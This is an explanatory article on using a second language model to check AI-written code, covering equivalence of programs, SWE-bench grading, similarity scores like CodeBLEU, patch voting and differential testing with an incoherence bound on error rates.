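# Checking AI-written code with a second model: why valid changes differ and what can be compared instead

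## What it means to check a code change with a second model

Programmers change shared software through diffs. A diff, or patch, lists the lines that a change adds to a codebase, marked with a plus sign, and the lines it removes, marked with a minus sign. A colleague usually reads the diff before it is merged, a step called code review. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, a request to merge a diff is called a pull request. Language models now write a large share of diffs, and a team that cannot read them all may ask a second model to check what the first one wrote.

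The second model can act as a *second author* or a *reviewer model*. A second author does the same task as the first model without seeing its diff, so the team ends up with two diffs. The team must then decide what to compare before it can use the second diff to check the first. A reviewer model reads the first model's diff and accepts or rejects it. This verdict is easy to act on, but it is only as reliable as the model's reading of the diff.

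Second authors have a long history in software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a vote among the outputs picks the answer. In differential testing, an engineer runs several versions on the same inputs and looks for discrepancies. Kessel and Atkinson (2024), in *N-Version Assessment and Enhancement of Generative AI*, propose reviving both methods with language models writing the code. They point out that one model is enough to start with, since it can produce different code each time it gets the same prompt. Reviewer models are closer to what working programmers already do. One practitioner post listed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes a set-up in which Claude writes the code, Codex reviews it and a third tool, Bugbot, does the triage.

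### More changes than readers

The demand for such checks comes from the volume of code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Midway through, the company's technical chief told staff to double their merged pull requests using AI. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

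The company coped mostly by shifting review to AI tools. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of all pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at around half. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that many defects do not lead to a revert. They also regard the company, which put no limit on its spending on AI tools, as an unusually favourable case.

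Much the same is happening inside the companies that build the models. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and a prediction by Anthropic that human review will become the bottleneck. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read what the first copy had produced. They propose instead that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, without AI help, and halt any work that those people cannot explain. A second model does not solve this problem, however well it checks, because a change can be correct without any human understanding it.

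### One task, three programs

Suppose the task is to remove repeats from a list while keeping the order of the items. Here are three short Python functions that a model might write for it.

```python
# Version A
def unique(xs):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))

# Version B
def unique(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out

# Version C
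def unique(xs):
    return list(set(xs))
```

Version A turns the items into the keys of a dictionary, a table in which each key can occur only once, and reads the keys back as a list. This preserves the order because `dict.fromkeys()` inserts the keys in the order in which it reads them, and the dictionary keeps them in that order. serhiy.storchaka (2021) confirmed the first point on Python's bug tracker. Python has guaranteed the second since version 3.7, and the change *bpo-33609* added that guarantee to the documentation. Version B goes through the list and appends each item that is not yet in the output. Version C passes the items through a set, which also drops repeats but does not guarantee their order. As steven.daprano (2020) wrote on the same tracker, "unordered" means that the language guarantees no particular order, not that a set has no order at all.

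| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 4]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` |
| `[1, 1, 9, 1, 9, 6, 9, 7]` | `[1, 9, 6, 7]` | `[1, 9, 6, 7]` | `[1, 7, 9, 6]` |
| `[[1], [1]]` | error | `[[1]]` | error |

The top row comes from a tutorial by Anthropic that uses B's loop. C is right on this input by luck, because the standard Python interpreter happens to store these small integers in ascending order and they first appear in the list in that same order. A programmer who tried C on this list alone would see nothing wrong. The fault is visible in the middle row, which shows C's output as printed in Finxter's *Python List*.

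The bottom row is different because its items are themselves lists, and Python doesn't allow a list as a dictionary key or set element. Dictionaries and sets find each item by its hash, a number computed from the item. If a list changed after insertion, its hash would change too, silently corrupting the dictionary or set. Real Python's *hashable* gives this as the reason lists are unhashable. So A stops with an error, while B returns `[[1]]` because it only checks whether two items are equal. The task never mentioned lists of lists, so it doesn't settle which result is right.

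### Text, structure and behaviour

Two programs can have the same text, character for character. They can have the same structure, meaning that a parser builds the same syntax tree from both. A syntax tree records how operations are nested and leaves out spacing and comments. Two programs can also have the same behaviour, called behavioural equivalence, meaning that they give the same result on every permitted input.

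Programs with identical text have identical syntax trees, and programs with identical syntax trees behave identically if they run in the same environment. But programs that behave identically can have different trees, and programs with identical trees can have different text. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) presents PatchDiff, a tool for finding behavioural differences between two patches. PatchDiff skips any pair that is syntactically identical apart from comments, since the two patches will not differ in behaviour.

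A is much more similar to C than to B in both its text and its syntax tree. A and C each call `list` on the result of another call that takes `xs`, and only the name of the inner function differs. B has an assignment, a loop, a condition and an append. But on ordinary lists, A and B always behave the same, while C sometimes behaves differently from both.

Behaviour needs to be defined carefully. Version B slows down on long lists because it compares each new item with every item it has kept, but most definitions of behaviour leave out speed. Error messages are harder to handle because their wording can change between Python releases. Real Python's *Python 3.14 Preview* shows that the message for using a list as a dictionary key became longer in that release. If a comparison counted the wording of errors as output, version A's behaviour would appear to change after an upgrade even though its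 code had not.

Reproducible builds are one area of software engineering where the strictest comparison is the right one. A build turns source code into the file that a computer runs, and it is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Independent parties can then rebuild a program and compare the results. A single differing bit needs an explanation, which may be a stray timestamp, another version of the compiler, or tampering.

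Running the task again to see whether the answer matches doesn't check a model's code the way it checks a build, because a model's input does not determine its output as a build's input is meant to. The request to remove repeats fits A and B equally well, and a model that chooses its words partly at random may write A on one run and B on the next. An engineer could remove the randomness and get the same diff twice, but the match would show only that the model had repeated itself, which it could do with C as easily as with A.

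### What no procedure can decide

Even if behaviour is what counts, no tool can correctly report, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program has it.

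No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. For any program P, we can write one program that returns 0 immediately and another that runs P and then returns 0. These two behave the same exactly when P finishes. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair could therefore decide for every program whether it finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

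The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many particular pairs are easy to compare. One list is enough to show that A and C differ. If two functions each take two one-byte numbers and every run finishes, a computer can compare them on all 65,536 possible inputs. A short argument shows that A and B agree on every list of numbers. A's dictionary and B's output both start empty. Suppose that at some point they hold the same items in the same order. If the next item is already there, neither changes; if it is new, both add it at the end. So they match after every item, including the last.

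The theorem rules out a general method that always answers and is always right, so practical methods guarantee less. For example, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, estimate how likely a program is to be right on a typical input rather than whether it is right on every input.

### Who says what the right output is

Even on a typical input, code is right only relative to a *specification*, which is whatever states what the code should do. A specification can be anything from a formal description to a user's complaint. Kessel and Atkinson use the example of a function that computes the greatest common divisor, whose specification consists of a function signature, one sentence of English and two worked cases.

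A task is *underspecified* if its specification permits more than one behaviour on some inputs. The list task is underspecified on `[[1], [1]]`, and nobody can say whether A and B are equivalent until the specification specifies whether lists of lists are permitted inputs. The same gap came up on Python's discussion forum, in the thread *Add list.remove_duplicates() method*, where someone proposed a built-in method for this job without explaining how it would work. Someone replied to ask whether it would use a set or dictionary, which would require the items to be hashable, or a slower method.

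Even with a complete specification, something must decide whether an output is right for a given input. This is called a *test oracle*, and it can be a person, an older version of the program or an expected value inside a test. Finding one that works automatically is called the oracle problem. Valentin and colleagues note that some bad behaviour, such as a crash or corrupted memory, is unmistakable, but that every other kind of oracle depends on the domain.

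A team could ask a model to write the tests as well. Kessel and Atkinson describe the resulting dilemma, in which tests of uncertain quality are used to judge code of uncertain quality. They propose generating many versions of both and comparing all the runs. Much of the appeal of having a second model write the code is that a team can notice when two programs give different outputs without knowing the right output in advance.

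### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from a benchmark called SWE-bench and its subset, SWE-bench Verified. The full set has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a real issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers resolved. The developers' change is the *reference patch*. The model under test gets the text of the issue and the codebase from before the fix, and has to produce a patch.

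Tests then act as the oracle. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests, both hidden from the model. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is applied, so they check that the issue is fixed. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after, so they check that the patch has not broken something else. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes both groups. Wang and colleagues add that the grader runs only the test files the developers changed in their fix, so a patch can pass without being run against the project's other test files.

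To build the Verified selection, OpenAI had 93 developers who knew Python screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set. Three developers labelled each task separately, and the most severe label counted, so one serious objection was enough to remove a task. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks for vague issue texts, tests that might reject valid fixes, or other faults. OpenAI then picked 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour.

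In program repair research, a patch that passes the tests used to grade it is called a *plausible patch*, whether or not it is correct. Wang and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user had reported that, with a setting called `evaluate` switched off, creating a point in the plane failed with an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were 1 and 2. This happened because, with the setting off, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returned something that Python treated as true for any number.

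The developers' reference patch makes the check explicitly test whether the imaginary part is nonzero. The patch from CodeStory, a coding tool, skips the check whenever `evaluate` is off. Both patches change only a line or two, remove the user's error, and pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff then generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while `evaluate` is off. The reference patch rejects the point, but CodeStory's patch accepts it.

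## Comparing the text of two changes, and where it fails

The easiest way to compare two patches is to compare their text. A team needs only the two diffs, so it does not have to install the project, start a database or run code that nobody has read. Running a project's code is often harder than expected. For *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) wanted to time patches on 632 benchmark tasks but had to drop 87 because the tests would not run repeatedly. Some of those tests relied on outside services that were no longer reachable.

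A match also shows more than a passing test does, because identical code in the same environment behaves the same even on inputs nobody thought to test. The team still has to check whether that behaviour is correct, but it has one program to examine instead of two.

Text comparison works best on mechanical edits, where the task all but dictates the diff. If the task is to raise the version of a library that a project uses, the whole change may be this:

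```diff
-requests==2.31.0
+requests==2.32.0
```

Renaming a function wherever it occurs may change hundreds of lines, but careful programmers would all make the same changes. If two versions differ, one author has usually missed a file or changed one that should have been left alone. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, found that exact matching also worked well for small bug fixes in Java, which usually had only one right fix. The share of a system's fixes that exactly matched the known fix had a correlation of 0.999 with programmers' scores, though across only three systems.

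Exact matches also occur on ordinary issues. Peng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench-Live, which draws on newer pull requests. When two of these models both solved an issue, their patches were identical, apart from comments and layout, in 29% to 36% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 16% to 37% on SWE-bench-Live. A team using two of these models could settle up to about a third of these comparisons without running any code.

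That estimate is probably favourable, because it covers only issues with a single failing test and only patches that passed. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues found that only 15 of 133 plausible patches matched the reference patch when comments were ignored. The overlap can be even smaller for security flaws. *AgenticRepair* (2026) describes a system that submitted 298 patches for known vulnerabilities, none identical to the reference patch. On average, the submitted patch and the reference patch shared about 12% of the lines that either one changed.

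Some matches may also occur because the models saw the developers' patches in training, since those patches have been public for years. On SWE-bench Verified, three of the four models matched the developers' patch more often than they matched any other model, and Claude matched it on 48% of the issues it solved. Peng and colleagues suggest that simple tasks lead everyone to the same direct fix. On SWE-bench-Live, Claude's rate fell to 26% while Qwen's rose from 40% to 56%, so neither explanation fits every model.

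### Where valid changes part

Suppose a shop's software looks up each customer's discount in a dictionary called `RATES`, which holds numbers between 0 and 1.

```python
def discount(customer):
    return RATES.get(customer)

def total(price, customer):
    return price * (1 - discount(customer))
```

For a customer who is not in the dictionary, `get` returns Python's empty value, `None`. Python cannot subtract `None` from 1, so the program crashes. The task is to charge such customers the full price. A programmer can fix this where the program looks up the rate or where it uses the rate:

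```python
# Patch 1, in discount()
    return RATES.get(customer, 0)

# Patch 2, in total()
    return price * (1 - (discount(customer) or 0))
```

The two patches have no changed lines in common, and both produce the right total. But any other function that calls `discount` will get 0 after patch 1 and `None` after patch 2.

Real fixes also differ in where they edit the code. *Agentless* (2024), which presents an early system for fixing SWE-bench issues, compares the locations edited by various tools with those edited by the developers. CodeStory's tool solved 43.0% of 300 issues, but its patches covered all the lines in the developers' patch on only 41.7%, so at least a few of its successful patches must not have edited some of those lines. Editing the right files doesn't guarantee a fix either. OpenCSG StarShip did so on 90.7% of the issues but solved only 23.7%.

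Programmers also choose between library calls. One of the issues that Peng and colleagues studied comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. It has a function that checks whether an installed package is recent enough, and the function crashed on version numbers such as `0.12dev`. The developers and the models chose between two ways of comparing versions:

```python
# The developers and DeepSeek, after trimming the version to its numbers
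LooseVersion(have_version) >= LooseVersion(version)

# GPT and Qwen
parse_version(have_version) >= parse_version(version)
```

Another choice is how to split the work into functions. In the shop's code, one author might do the lookup inside `total`, while another writes a helper for it:

```python
# Patch 1
def total(price, customer):
    return price * (1 - RATES.get(customer, 0))

# Patch 2
def rate_for(customer):
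    return RATES.get(customer, 0)

def total(price, customer):
    return price * (1 - rate_for(customer))
```

Names are up to the author, and so is the order of two lines when neither depends on the other:

```python
# Names
rate = RATES.get(customer, 0)    # Patch 1
r = RATES.get(customer, 0)       # Patch 2

# Order, patch 1
tax = price * TAX_RATE
saving = price * rate

# Order, patch 2
saving = price * rate
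tax = price * TAX_RATE
```

Finally, some authors tidy up as they go. Here the second patch also deletes an import that the file no longer uses:

```diff
# Patch 1
-    return RATES.get(customer)
+    return RATES.get(customer, 0)

# Patch 2
-import logging
-    return RATES.get(customer)
+    return RATES.get(customer, 0)
```

All of these patches do what the task requires. A patch with `RATES.get(customer, 1)` differs from the first patch by only one character, but it fails the task because it gives every unknown customer a 100% discount.

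Together, these choices allow many different patches for the same task. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects patches from many models and tools for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. After removing duplicates and near-duplicates, it still had an average of 44.83 patches per task that passed the official tests. Some of these are probably wrong in ways the tests miss, but a second author can still solve a task correctly in many ways.

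### Removing differences that do not matter

The usual remedy for trivial differences is normalisation, which puts both programs into one standard form before comparing them. Agentless parses the original and patched code into syntax trees, then prints the trees as code in a fixed layout, without comments or docstrings (the descriptions programmers put at the top of functions). The diff between the two printouts is the normalised patch. Peng and colleagues counted matches in much the same way, but compared whole files instead of diffs.

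Even this light normalisation can make two programs look identical when they behave differently. A Python program can read its own docstrings while it runs, and some command-line tools print them as help text, so two programs that differ only in a docstring can produce different output. But such cases are rare, and normalisation takes almost no effort.

But it removes none of the differences in the shop example. A tool could also rename local variables in order of appearance, which would make `rate` and `r` match. To ignore the order of two lines, it would have to establish that neither affects the other. Helper functions are harder still, and Peng and colleagues warn that they still count two patches as different when one only moves the same logic into a helper. To recognise that a fix in `discount` and a fix in `total` lead to the same totals, a tool would have to work out what the program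 does, which goes beyond comparing text.

### Similarity scores

If exact matching is too strict, a team can measure how similar two programs are. One simple method is to split each program into tokens (words, names and punctuation marks), then divide the number of distinct tokens the two programs share by the number of distinct tokens found in either. Here are the scores for the three list programs from earlier, A (dictionary), B (loop) and the faulty C (set).

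| Pair | Tokens in both | Tokens in either | Overlap | Same result on every list of numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 21 | 0.38 | yes |
| A and C | 8 | 12 | 0.67 | no |

A shares `def`, `unique`, `xs`, `return`, the colon and the two round brackets with both B and C. It also shares a full stop with B and `list` with C. B's loop adds many tokens that A lacks, so B, the correct program, scores far below C, the faulty one.

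CodeBLEU, which Ren and colleagues introduced, is a more careful score. It builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation that measures how many short runs of words a translation has in common with a reference translation. CodeBLEU adds three terms that suit code and takes a weighted sum:

```text
CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · weighted n-gram match
         + γ · syntax-tree match + δ · data-flow match
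```

An n-gram is a run of n tokens in a row. The weighted n-gram match looks at single tokens and gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. The syntax-tree match is the share of the reference program's subtrees that also occur in the candidate, ignoring names. The data-flow match does the same for links that show which variable a value came from. Ren and colleagues tried seven sets of weights and recommended 0.1 for each of the two n-gram matches and 0.4 for each of the other two, so structure counts four times as much as wording. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used the same weights to measure how differently models write their programs.

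The extra terms do help when only names differ. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a correct candidate differs from the reference only in a variable name. It scores 75.71 on BLEU, 76.46 on the weighted n-gram match and 100 on each of the other two terms. With the recommended weights, its total is 7.6 + 7.6 + 40 + 40, or about 95.2 out of 100.

In another example, the candidate is wrong but scores high. It should compute an average and return it as `y`, but it returns `x`. It scores 95.47 on BLEU, almost 20 points more than the correct program with the renamed variable, and 100 on the syntax-tree match. Only the data-flow match detects the mistake. That match would help little with versions A and C, because both results come from `xs`, and nothing in either text shows that only A keeps the items in order.

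Ren and colleagues compared CodeBLEU scores with programmers' ratings on three kinds of task and found correlations between 0.97 and 0.98. But each correlation was calculated from the average scores of only three or four systems. *PROBE* (2026) also finds that CodeBLEU broadly agrees with correctness when it compares whole models, even when each program is scored by its best match among all the available reference solutions. A team checking a change has to judge one patch, and a score that ranks models roughly correctly can still be a poor guide to any single program.

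Even a ranking of models by CodeBLEU can be badly wrong. In *CONCUR* (2026), 23 models wrote Java programs with several threads, which run side by side and can interfere with one another. A checking tool then explored the orders in which the threads could run. The small model Zephyr passed 4 of the 115 tasks on its first attempts and averaged a CodeBLEU of 0.53, while Llama 3.3 passed 57 but averaged 0.51.

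Text similarity is even less reliable for judging individual programs. *PCEval* (2026) tested code for Arduino boards, small computers that control lights, motors and sensors. On one task, GPT-4.1's working programs had an average similarity score of 0.53, and its failing programs averaged 0.52. One wrong pin number can stop a device from working but hardly changes the score. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) examined programs a model had translated from compiled code back into source code. Many with a BLEU score above 0.9 failed the check, and many below 0.7 passed.

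Some evidence supports comparing text. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each programming problem once and then ten more times, and used the average CodeBLEU between the first answer and the others as a measure of confidence. A randomly chosen correct program would score higher than a randomly chosen faulty one an estimated 74% to 81% of the time on Python problems, depending on the model, and 66% to 69% of the time on Java problems. Guessing would give 50%.

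So similarity does carry information, perhaps because a model tends to write similar programs for problems it can solve. But these figures come from eleven attempts at each problem, and a team with one second author has only two attempts to compare. Bouchard and colleagues also got better results on Python, 83% to 87%, when a model judged whether the programs were equivalent. On Java, that method did about as well as CodeBLEU.

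Researchers still use similarity scores. *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (Macháček, Grishina and colleagues, 2025) lists exact match and CodeBLEU among the established measures for program repair, and uses them alongside benchmarks that have tests. That is a sensible use, since the scores are quick to compute, but a team that accepted patches scoring above some threshold would accept version C and reject version B.

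### Voting over patches

Text matching has worked better for choosing among many patches from one system. Agentless generated 40 patches for each issue and used tests to discard the worst. It then normalised the rest and submitted the most common one. With GPT-4o, it solved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue.

Correct patches can split such a vote when their text differs. Suppose ten patches pass the tests. Six are correct but come in three different versions, with two copies of each. The other four make the same mistake in identical text. The incorrect patch wins by four votes to two, although most of the patches are correct. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) attributes many of its system's missed fixes to ties like this, where several patches did equally well on the tests and the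 vote favoured the most frequent one.

Even so, voting has performed well against other selection methods. *Co-PatcheR* (2025) compared three ways of choosing among the same 60 patches for each issue, after the same tests had removed some. Majority voting solved 46.0% of the issues, ranking by Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 45.0%, and a model trained to score patches solved 36.4%. Voting also doesn't need a model to read the patches, whereas Claude has to read every one that passes the tests.

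Later systems mostly still relied on agreement between patches but changed what counts as agreeing. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes several of them. Augment Agent gives OpenAI's o1 model the issue and all the patches and has it pick the majority solution, so two patches can count as the same solution even if their text differs. SWE-RL first groups patches that pass the same tests, then votes only within the best group. Other systems have a model review the patches before the vote. According to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, this review makes up for two weaknesses of voting, which ignores what a patch contains and favours whatever the model is inclined to write.

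*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) replaces the vote with tests. Its system makes eight attempts at each issue, each producing a patch and some tests. It then runs every attempt's tests on all the patches and chooses by the results, without a model as judge. The eight attempts yielded 5.59 different patches on average, so a vote over text would have few matching patches to count. The system still uses the text to break ties, by choosing the shortest patch.

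### Whether the differences matter when the code runs

Patches that differ in text and pass the same tests may still differ in ways that matter to users, such as speed. Peng and colleagues measured this on 339 issues whose tests were suitable for timing. On 262 of them, or 77%, the four models and the developers produced at least two different patches that passed. On 38 issues, all five patches differed.

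For each of the 262 issues, they ran the test that exposes the bug on every patch, usually thousands of times, in five separate batches. They counted the instructions the processor executed and measured the time taken. The patches differed by more than chance would easily explain on 42% of the issues in instruction count, and on 35% in time. With their threshold, chance would produce such a difference on about 13 of the 262 issues even if all the patches were equally fast.

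Most of these differences are tiny. On the median issue, the typical spread between patches was 0.21% of the average instruction count. On one issue in xarray, a library for scientific data, the five patches all had different text but used only two approaches. GPT, Claude and the developers used one, and DeepSeek and Qwen used the other. The timings differed clearly between the two groups, with no difference found within either, so comparing the patches' text would give five solutions instead of two.

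On the Astropy issue, the patches differed widely in running time. The developers had recently removed a slow-loading library, `pkg_resources`, which cut the package's load time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds. Their fix for the crash, like DeepSeek's, avoided that library, and the repeated test took 3.97 seconds. GPT's and Qwen's patches used the library again, and the test took 9.15 seconds. Claude's patch used it only when the lighter method failed, and the test took 5.49 seconds. All five patches passed. A developer comparing the diffs would have seen immediately that three of them contained the line `from pkg_resources import parse_version`.

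## The case for comparing what the programs do

A team can run two patches on the same inputs and compare the outputs instead of comparing the patches as text. In the shop example, one order from an unknown customer is enough to show that `RATES.get(customer, 0)` and `RATES.get(customer, 1)` behave differently. On a price of 100, the first charges 100 and the second charges nothing.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the main argument for this method. If two programs written to the same specification give different outputs on the same input, at least one of them has a bug. A team can therefore look for mistakes in code that has no tests yet. Matching outputs only make it more likely that both programs are right.

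### From compilers to language models

This is called differential testing, and engineers used it long before language models could write code. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) describes testing C compilers, which translate C code into machine code, at the computer maker Digital. He called judging a test's result the "ugliest problem in testing". A computer can generate millions of test programs, but nobody can work out by hand what each should print. So he gave each test program to several compilers and looked only at the cases where the results differed or a compiler crashed or ran forever.

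Much of the work went into the test inputs. Random characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler, so McKeeman used tests at seven levels, from random characters to complete programs that resembled real ones. Even the simple tests found faults. One compiler crashed on the number `1E1000`, and another could not read a number with too many leading zeros.

McKeeman treated a difference as only a possible bug, because the C standard leaves some results up to the compiler. When two compilers gave different results, his system regenerated the test program with a check around each arithmetic operation. If the program turned out to break the standard's rules, the system threw the test away.

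The method needs several programs that do the same job. C had many compilers, but most software exists in only one version. Kessel and Atkinson point out that engineers therefore usually compare a program with its own older versions. Google's engineers worked this way when *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) surveyed 117 of them. Comparison with an older version can reveal that a change broke something, but it can't check a new feature, because the older version doesn't have it. A language model can write a second version of the new feature to compare with the first.

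### Why a disagreement implies an error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) formalized the argument as a theorem in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, the conference version of their 2025 work on estimating correctness without oracles.

Take one task and assume that it has exactly one correct function, f, which gives the right output for every permitted input. A model's programs for the task vary at random, and so do the inputs, which come from a distribution that should resemble typical use. Two probabilities then describe the model on this task:

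```text
error        E = probability that a program P gives P(x) ≠ f(x)
incoherence  I = probability that two programs P and Q, written
                 independently, give P(x) ≠ Q(x)

Theorem:     I ≤ 2E
```

If P and Q are both right on x, both return f(x), so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. P and Q are each wrong with probability E, so the probability that they disagree is at most 2E.

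A team can't measure a model's error rate (E) without knowing the right outputs, but it can measure how often the model's programs disagree with each other (I) by running them. If they disagree 10% of the time, the model's error rate is at least 5%.

The theorem gives no upper limit on the error. Suppose a model writes version A of the list program for some requests and the faulty version C for the rest, and C gets the order wrong on half of all inputs. Two programs then disagree only if one is A, the other is C, and C gets the input wrong.

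| Share of A | Share of C | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The incoherence is the same whether the model is mostly right or mostly wrong, and it is zero if the model always makes the same mistake.

Valentin and colleagues state the theorem for one model, but the proof also works for two. If the first model's error is E₁ and the second's is E₂, their programs disagree with probability at most E₁ + E₂. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, and the team knows from experience that the second model is wrong on at most 2%, then the first must be wrong on at least 8%. Without that knowledge, the team can conclude only that the two error rates add up to at least 10%. The limit holds even if the models tend to fail on the same inputs, though comparing the programs doesn't reveal mistakes they share.

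Valentin and colleagues say that their method never raises a false alarm, which is true if each task has only one correct function. But when a task permits several behaviours, two correct programs can disagree, as versions A and B do on lists of lists.

### How many runs are enough

If a team finds no disagreement, it will want to know how much that is worth. Valentin and colleagues consider a trial in which the model writes two new programs and both run on one random input. If the incoherence is at least ε, a trial shows no disagreement with probability at most 1 − ε, and N trials in a row show none with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, the team needs

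```text
N = log(δ) / log(1 − ε), rounded up
```

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the fraction comes to 298.07, so the team needs 299 trials. If the incoherence is 1% or more, 299 trials will reveal at least one disagreement at least 95% of the time. The team would need up to 18,445 trials to measure the incoherence to within one percentage point with the same confidence.

Inputs cost almost nothing, but each trial also needs two new programs, so 299 trials need 598 programs. GPT-4o's programs in the experiment cost about a fifth of a cent each, so the programs for one short function would cost roughly $1.24. Valentin and colleagues considered this too expensive for a whole benchmark, so they generated a fixed number of programs for each task and reused them on many inputs. The result describes the model only approximately, because a sample of ten programs may not include a mistake that the model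 makes on one request in a hundred.

A team with a first and a second author usually wants to know about the two programs it already has. The same formula is easy to apply to them because it requires no new programs. If the two programs differ on at least 1% of inputs, running both on 299 random inputs will reveal a difference at least 95% of the time. If they differ on only one input in a million, the same chance of finding a difference takes about three million inputs.

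### The experiment with sixteen models

Valentin and colleagues tested the method on 16 models released up to mid-2025, using two benchmarks of short Python functions, MBPP (426 tasks in the version they used) and HumanEval (164 tasks). Each model wrote ten programs for each task. The researchers then made 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs, for example by swapping two items in a list.

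They first compared the programs with the benchmark's correct solution to find the tasks on which a model made errors. They then compared the programs only with each other. On average, the programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66% of the HumanEval ones.

The remaining third matters to a team that relies on agreement, because programs that agreed were wrong less often but still made many errors. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, they were wrong on 19% of inputs, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the error rate was 5% on such tasks, compared with 11% over all tasks.

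The number of programs made a large difference. With GPT-4o, the method detected these shares of the tasks with errors:

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval | Cost of all MBPP programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 77% | 83% | $22.03 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

Generating 50 programs instead of 10 took five times the compute and added between eight and nine percentage points on MBPP and eleven on HumanEval. The top row is closest to a team with one second author, and in that row the method missed most of the tasks with errors. A second author from another company might do better, but this experiment compared programs only with others from the same model.

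Increasing the number of inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 helped much less, raising GPT-4o's detection rate on MBPP from 71% to 74% and leaving it unchanged on HumanEval. If a model writes nearly the same program every time, there is little to compare, and making its choice of words more random helped more. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0.2 to 1 increased the detection rate from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval.

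This also helps explain why the method worked worst on some of the better models. Llama 3.1 8B, the least accurate of the 16, was so inconsistent that the method detected over 90% of the tasks where it made errors on both benchmarks. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rates were 40% and 28%. On HumanEval, Claude's programs were wrong on 6.1% of inputs overall and on 5.3% where they never disagreed, so a user could learn almost nothing from their agreement.

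Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models in two ways, by the share of tasks with any error and by the share with any disagreement. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean the same order. The researchers conclude that benchmarks could do without correct solutions, which take people a long time to write. This seems too strong, because the rankings agree less when error and disagreement are averaged over inputs. On MBPP, DeepSeek-V3 had the second-lowest average error but only the tenth-lowest average disagreement. As with CodeBLEU, a method that ranks models well may still be poor at judging a single program. Valentin and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to harder tasks or other languages.

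### Picking a winner by its behaviour

You can't tell from a disagreement alone which program is wrong. If a team has many programs, it can group those that behave alike and choose one from the largest group. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, wrote a huge number of programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the example tests. It then grouped the rest by their outputs on newly generated inputs and submitted one program from each of the largest groups.

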